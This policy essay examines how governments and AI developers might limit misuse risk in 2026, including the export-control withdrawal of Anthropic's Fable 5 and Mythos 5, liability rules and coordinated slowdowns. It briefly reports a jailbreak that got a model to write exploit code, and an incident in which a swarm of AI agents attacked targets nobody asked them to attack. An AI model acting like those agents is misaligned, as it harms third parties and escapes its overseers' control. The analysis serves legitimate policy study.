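The benefit of taking a poorly protected model off the market depends on how well the next weakest model is protected. When several models are almost equally weak, a minimum safety standard for all of them works much better than an order against one. Suppose that 1,000 attackers always choose the least protected of three equally capable models, and that 1% would succeed with model A, 10% with B and 8% with C. If the government takes B off the market, the attackers move to C, and successful attacks fall only from 100 to 80. If it requires B and C to be as well protected as A, successful attacks fall to 10.

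### Approval before release

Requiring approval lets a government act before a model reaches any attacker outside the company, which is especially important for open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that by the end of 2025 more than 700 models had completed the filing China requires before public release. They conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. However, China's assessments mainly cover content, so they are weaker evidence that reviewers can catch a model that would help with a cyberattack.

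Approval can fail to limit total risk if officials judge each model against those already available, because they could then approve all twenty models in the earlier example. They would instead need to judge each model against a limit on total risk.

Approval before release also comes too late to prevent the misuse or theft of a model that the company is still testing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

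On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client guide, describes this as the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

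Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had found a jailbreak. At least five other companies called the administration. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, its new model. According to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Anthropic did not agree, and that evening it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

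According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

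iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter gave as its reason an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because of the risk of diversion to military intelligence. Lutnick did not explain what made the risk unacceptable, but Anthropic understood that the government was acting on Amazon's report.

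Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and found that all could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

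Anthropic defended itself with a marginal-risk argument that included other companies' models in the baseline. The argument was persuasive about this jailbreak, which gave attackers nothing new. But officials also feared that hostile users would get past the safeguards more generally, and the comparison with the eight weaker models could not address that concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but argued that monitoring would let it detect and stop attackers quickly.

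The Commerce Department partly lifted the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had found the safeguards against diversion appropriate for a list of approved organisations. The list consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

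By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The order therefore produced some lasting changes, although it is unclear how much they reduced the risk of an attack.

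### Criticism of the June order

Lawyers questioned whether Commerce had the authority to issue the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented because the order restricted people's use of a model that stayed on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review blog called it odd that the department had relied on a rule specific to military intelligence. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked for the order's factual basis and for proof that officials had followed the required process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

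Other critics were more worried about what would follow. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up the voluntary framework for testing models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. By October the administration still had not published the framework. Conner (2026) pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

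Conner had made the case in more detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. But without public rules, a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure, let companies go to court, and perhaps keep the power to override a restriction. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law.

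Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order pushed customers towards Chinese open-weight models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could download it and run it on their own hardware. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. Chinese models had also already been gaining users since late 2024. Still, if an order drives attackers from a closed model with safeguards to an open-weight one, it could raise total risk.

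The order also shows the limits of acting on one developer at a time. An export-control letter like this goes to a single company, often in confidence, so the government can act quickly but needs a separate letter for each developer. An official told Axios that no other model then met the bar set by Mythos, which may explain why only Anthropic received a letter. The order still affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused, but it had no published standard to meet.

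thenote.app's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* makes a broader objection: the problem is the general growth of AI capabilities, which no order against a single model can solve. What followed the 19-day withdrawal supports this, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 in cyber ability by November.

### The request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to leave further work to small teams coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA had made the request some weeks earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had also told the government about faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent.

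OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). The table compares it with the press reports.

| Question | Press reports | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| What did the companies find? | Progress that could plausibly break important encryption with enough computing power | Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, with no immediate threat to the public |
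| Did the NSA ask for a pause? | Yes | No mention of a request |
| Did the companies pause? | Unclear whether all did | No mention of a pause |
| Who can see the work? | A small team at each company, if it agreed to the request | Access is restricted, and the companies will not publish their methods |
| Should research slow down? | Some officials feared that China could steal the results | Slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries |

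The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement confirms that the companies reported the weaknesses and consulted the government on what to disclose. It doesn't establish whether the NSA asked for a pause or whether any company agreed to one.

Because the companies made their discoveries separately, the government has good reason to approach them together. Suppose that three American laboratories and one foreign laboratory each have an independent 30% chance of finding a serious weakness within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. It falls to 66% if the government persuades one American laboratory to stop, and to 30% if all three American laboratories stop.

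But a lower chance of discovery isn't always safer. The companies keep looking because if the foreign laboratory found the weakness first and kept it secret, nobody else would know to replace the vulnerable systems. A government could reduce the danger of theft without losing the warning by limiting who does the research and how they store the results, as the reported request for small teams would have done.

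This approach was better suited than the June order to a danger that several companies share. An agency that hears from several developers can see that they are heading towards the same discovery, even if none of them knows it. However, a private request has no legal force, and outsiders can't check who complied. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

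### Liability when several companies contribute

Courts could discourage weak safeguards by making developers pay for the harm that follows. But courts usually hold a defendant liable only if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This test fails in the earlier asbestos example, because each of the five mine operators can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway.

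Some courts have made exceptions. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, recover damages from any employer that had materially increased their risk. In 2006 it limited each employer's liability to its own share of the damages. Parliament soon restored full liability, but only for mesothelioma.

Victims can recover much less under shared liability than under full liability. Suppose an attacker uses three models to cause $900 million of damage, and any two would have been enough. Under the usual test, each developer could escape liability. With full liability, victims could collect the whole $900 million from any one developer. If each developer owed an equal share, and one was bankrupt and another was out of reach abroad, victims would get only $300 million.

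AI misuse also differs from asbestos in ways that make these exceptions harder to apply:

- Every mine exposed the worker to asbestos, but a developer whose model the attacker never used did not contribute to the attack.
- An attacker deliberately chooses to cause the harm, and courts may decide that this relieves the developer of responsibility, especially if the misuse was hard to foresee.
- Someone must establish which models the attacker used, and an open-weight model may leave no record.
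- The damage from a biological attack could far exceed everything the developers own.

Liability law also differs between countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI, so cases depend on state law and existing doctrines. The EU withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, but its revised rules on defective products treat AI systems as products and hold their makers strictly liable. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put those rules into national law.

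Liability gives companies a reason to keep safeguards that no regulator has thought to require. But it deters them mainly through fear of a future judgment, so it is a weak defence against a rare catastrophe and can't replace minimum safety standards. A monitor's case records could help victims show which models contributed to the harm, although companies that expected this might report less.

### Foreign developers and released models

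A government can control which models companies sell in its own market, but it has much less power over a model that a foreign company offers elsewhere, and it can't recall model files that a developer has already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the data centres that many people would rely on to run the largest models. A government could require their owners to look for signs of misuse, but this would miss attackers who have their own hardware or use a host in another country.

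During 2026 some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models. Companies campaigned against the idea. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be terrible, because open-weight models promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to their own needs. But it argues that developers of open-weight models, like developers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

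Opponents of restrictions make two main arguments. Just Security published a warning that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead governments, universities and small companies to build on Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

Both arguments are stronger against a ban than against testing before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed. A government could let developers publish most models and withhold approval only from those that would push total risk above its limit. If Chinese developers published equally capable models, American restrictions would achieve little more than a delay.

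American law is another obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether a model's files count as speech, but wants any licensing system to protect free speech in case they do. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A specific law from Congress would probably be legally safer than another improvised use of export controls.

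### Whether a floor protects large companies

Critics also say a safeguard floor would protect large companies from competition. If testing and monitoring cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Large companies may also help write the rules. The common scale for jailbreaks, for example, comes from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

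Exempting small companies would solve the cost problem but could undermine the minimum safety standard, because attackers could use a small company's dangerous model. The standard should therefore depend on what a model can do, not on its developer's revenue. Most small companies' models would fall below the capability threshold, so those companies would pay nothing. For the others, a public institute could run the tests free of charge. The rule could also set the required level of protection and let companies choose how to meet it, so that small companies could use a cheaper method.

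Even with these measures, small open-weight developers might still have to release less capable models to meet the minimum safety standard. Whether that burden is justified depends mostly on how dangerous the withheld abilities are.

### Strengthening society's defences

A government can also make attacks less likely to succeed, whichever model the attacker uses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. They also think society changes more slowly than AI capabilities do, because people and organisations need time to adapt.

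Resilience can reduce the risk that safeguards on closed models can't address. In an earlier example, 25 of 1,000 attackers would still succeed with the best open-weight model even if every closed model had perfect safeguards. If better defences stopped two in five of those attacks, 15 would succeed.

The cryptography discoveries are a good example. The weaknesses do not affect the new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, so an organisation that adopts those standards is protected whether an American company, a foreign laboratory or a thief learns how to exploit the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Switching won't protect messages that someone has already copied and may be able to decrypt later.

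But the slow pace of change that Kapoor and colleagues describe also applies to defenders, and rushing them can cause problems. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had caused outages. A monitor could help by telling organisations which weaknesses attackers are likely to exploit first.

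Restrictions on AI can also weaken these defences. The June order took Mythos away from partners that were using it to find and fix flaws, and the new filter on Fable interrupted some routine debugging. To defend against cyberattacks, a government might do better to give trusted defenders early access to a model than to withhold it from everyone. Biological defences, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, take longer to build and are harder to update after an attack begins, so the case for withholding a model until they are ready is stronger.

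## Coordinated slowing among competitors

Developers could also agree to slow down, with a government permitting the agreement or checking that everyone keeps it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because a company that pauses alone falls behind. An agreement among all the leading developers would remove that reason. New dangerous abilities would also reach attackers later, leaving more time to build protections and fix vulnerable systems, though the agreement wouldn't strengthen any existing safeguard.

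### The calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Two developments had changed that: since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

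Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer hosts embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

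Both of Amodei's reasons concern models acting on their own, although the essay also lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks. The case for slowing down to prevent misuse needs separate evidence, which a monitor could supply.

Rivals endorsed the essay within hours, though their commitments were much narrower than their endorsements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

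| Company | Response in September | Steps by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised embedded evaluators | Signed the White House accord, admitted METR's team, adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones, and delayed training its next model |
| OpenAI | Promised embedded evaluators | Signed the accord and agreements with four evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis endorsed the direction and said the details needed work | Google signed the accord |
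| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Musk endorsed the essay | Signed the accord |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories include Meta and Nvidia, dates from 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms. Basu summarises its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing, which falls short of an agreement to slow down.

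On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the plan be made law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the use of AI to improve AI and how fast the frontier advances. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

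In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume that a company applies the waiting period to every new model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
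|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland puts the delay from the six-week pretraining pause at only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

The waiting period does little to directly reduce misuse. It restricts only how a company uses a new model in its own research, so the company could still sell the model to the public on the first day. An agreement aimed at misuse would have to cover releases, safeguards or both.

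### What competition law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds almost automatically, including plain agreements between rivals to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies four ways safety cooperation could raise antitrust concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and sharing competitively sensitive information. The table shows how these concerns apply to agreements that developers might make.

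| Agreement | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| Test one another's models | Testers could learn about a rival's unreleased products |
| Share reports of incidents and near misses | The reports could reveal product plans |
| Adopt a common minimum safeguard | Large companies could choose a standard that small rivals can't afford |
| Delay releases or cap the computing power used for training | The companies would be limiting output |
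| Exchange training schedules to prove that nobody is cheating | Schedules are among a developer's most sensitive information |
| Let each company work on different dangerous abilities | The companies would be dividing the market |

AI companies face less legal risk when they agree on safeguards than when they agree to slow development. An agreement to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. The Court held that Congress, not the industry, decides whether competition is too dangerous.

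Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers filed a class action over the September statements on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. They rely on public statements and press reports and cite no leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

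Companies can publicly agree that AI should slow down without agreeing on what each of them will do, and the endorsements contained no shared schedule or limit. But the suit gives companies a reason to avoid working out the details that would make a slowdown effective.

### The waiver and the alternatives

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors hold certain safety conversations. Constantin reports that governments would only have to permit the discussions, not take part in them. The request seems to have grown since. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

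Felstead proposes two kinds of reform. First, Congress could legally protect safety cooperation, modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Under a 1984 law, for example, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. Second, regulators could publish guidance on what they allow. This would be quicker, since American regulators had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors until 2024, but guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the four consumers.

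Companies may already have more freedom to work together on safety than they think. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several ways to do so, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Rivals can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. If Congress passed one, the companies would not need a private agreement, which is an advantage of Amodei's November proposal over the September one.

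An American waiver wouldn't protect developers from European regulators, and the European Union has no equivalent to grant. Before 2004, companies could ask the European Commission to exempt an individual agreement. Now they must judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify its restrictions, and they risk a fine if a regulator disagrees. Constantin notes that the Commission has since written only one informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability. EU law also exempts some joint research, but that doesn't help companies that agree to do less research.

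### Why an agreement needs a monitor

Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In the table, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A does better by slowing too (4 instead of 3). If B races, A does better by racing (2 instead of 0). Both companies would most like both to slow, but neither wants to slow alone. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will slow. Slowing is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A slows only if p is at least two thirds.

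With a monitor, A can be willing to slow down even if it trusts B less. If B races in secret and the monitor discovers it halfway through the agreed period, A can start racing too. A then gets 1 instead of 0, and B gets 2.5 instead of 3.

| When the monitor discovers secret racing | Confidence in B that A needs |
|---|---|
| Never | 67% |
| Halfway through the period | 40% |
| After a tenth of the period | 10% |

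Verification matters even more if cheating is tempting. If racing against a company that slows were worth 5 instead of 3, A would race even if A were certain that B would slow. But if the monitor could discover cheating before two thirds of the period had passed, slowing would again be the better choice for a company that trusted its rival. These figures assume that the honest company can catch up as soon as it learns that its rival is cheating. If cheating gave a company a permanent lead, the company would gain more from it, so the monitor would have to discover it sooner.

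To check on each other directly, the companies would have to exchange training schedules, computing budgets and release dates, the facts that competition law most discourages rivals from sharing. They could instead give this information to a monitor, which could tell each company only whether the others were complying.

The monitor also needs access to internal work, because a company could delay its releases while still improving unreleased models. Embedded evaluators could observe this. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

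### A developer that stays out

Perfect verification can't save an agreement if an important developer doesn't join. Suppose a third company keeps racing and takes so many customers that slowing together is worth only 1 each to A and B. If the other numbers stay the same, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Even if each could see the other keeping its promise, both would prefer to abandon the agreement and get 2 each.

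How long the agreement lasts depends on how far behind the outsider is. If the leaders were five months ahead, as they recently were in cyber ability, and halved their speed while the outsider kept its pace, the lead would disappear after ten months. If they halted completely, it would disappear after five.

A slowdown by the leaders alone could also leave defenders with less warning. Suppose the leaders would reach a dangerous cyber ability in January and an open-weight developer in June. Defenders would have five months to study the ability and fix vulnerable systems. If the leaders slowed so that they also reached it in June, defenders would lose those months, while attackers would still get the open-weight model on the same date. An agreement that delayed public release but allowed testing and early access for trusted defenders would avoid this.

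### Starting and ending a slowdown

Developers would need to agree on what would trigger a slowdown before any of them reached that point, because afterwards each would know whether it was ahead. Possible triggers differ in how much judgement they require.

| Rule | What starts the slowdown | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Any significantly more capable model | A fixed time, unless a regulator extends it |
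| Coordinated pause | A model crosses an agreed safety threshold | The developers have investigated and put precautions in place |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | A date set in advance | The government raises the cap |
| Limit on total risk | The monitor finds the total too high | The total falls below a lower level |

Felstead lists a coordinated pause among the ways developers could cooperate. A pause responds directly to danger, but companies could argue over whether a model had crossed the threshold. Lifland prefers caps on computing power and considers disputed judgements about risk unavoidable, given the state of the science. A cap doesn't require an estimate of danger, but it could restrict harmless work and miss a dangerous model that needed little computing power.

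For misuse, a sensible trigger would depend on both a model's capability and its safeguards. Developers might agree to hold back releases when any member's model crosses a biological capability threshold in tests without safeguards, and skilled testers can defeat its safeguards within a set number of hours. The monitor would apply the same test to every model, and a developer could release its model once the safeguards lasted long enough.

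A limit on total risk should have one level that starts a slowdown and a lower one that ends it. If the slowdown began at 60 successful attackers in 1,000 and ended at 59, a small measurement error could restart it every month. Ending it at 50 would avoid that. But an open-weight model that nobody can recall might keep the total too high for the slowdown to end, so members would need to be able to end it anyway if the monitor found that it no longer reduced the risk.

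The agreement must also specify what happens if the evidence is unclear when the slowdown period ends. For fraud, developers could return to their normal pace unless the monitor objected, but for biological weapons they should stay slow until the monitor is satisfied, since a mistake could be irreversible.

### Collusion and the leaders' advantage

An agreement to slow down would give AI companies much of the benefit of a cartel. They could spend less on training, sell their current models for longer and worry less about a rival soon launching a better one. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the old ones. The companies might profit at the public's expense even if their safety concerns are sincere. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit don't claim that the concerns are fake, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call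 the request for an exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging".

This objection is strong against a broad exemption but weaker against narrow permission for talks that an official attends. A government could restrict the talks to named dangers, forbid discussion of prices, publish any agreement and let the permission expire after a year. It could also set the limit itself after hearing from customers and smaller developers. Hanley and Rao don't reject safety talks altogether, and they suggest how to structure them until Washington provides leadership.

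A slowdown could also preserve the current ranking of companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, published before the September essay, compares Amodei's support for blocking unsafe models to drug companies designing an approval process costly enough to keep generics off the market.

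The leaders could gain or lose, depending on the rule. Expensive tests for every developer would favour large companies. A limit on only the most capable models would reduce the leaders' revenue and hold them back while others caught up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show they were seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic partly met that challenge with its 14-day wait and delayed training run, though neither appears to have hurt it much.

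### Competition with China

Sacks and other critics also argue that slowing down would let adversaries with fewer scruples catch up. If American companies waited, the world's most capable model might be a Chinese open-weight model with weak safeguards.

Amodei accepts part of this objection. He writes that a slowdown longer than the American lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead and create a national security risk. The November essay combines slowing at home with tighter export controls, which could lengthen the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts this would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible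 to show that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

Governments may find it easier to agree on preventing misuse than on the pace of development, because none of them wants terrorists to have a biological weapon, whichever country is ahead in AI. Amodei considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement, followed by joint rules for testing models before release and then a limit on recursive self-improvement. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could give each government early notice of a danger that affects both, though it can't verify compliance.

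### Whether the danger justifies the delay

Slowing down also delays AI's benefits, and the people who lose most may be those who are ill now. Amodei's essay describes how his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. A slowdown would certainly cause such losses, to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Evidence that AI has greatly increased serious misuse is still limited, so slowing the whole industry because of misuse could be premature.

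*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the danger justifies far more slowing than Amodei proposes. Häggström compares the industry to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous abilities, as Häggström supposes, the 14-day waiting periods would add 12 weeks in total.

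The disagreement is partly about what people would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study failures in real models. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. It is easier to test whether waiting helps with misuse. Three months is enough to repair a filter or patch a known flaw in many systems, but not to build a national stockpile of protective equipment. A monitor could therefore recommend a delay only where it could name the work that would reduce the danger, and check during the delay whether anyone was doing that work.
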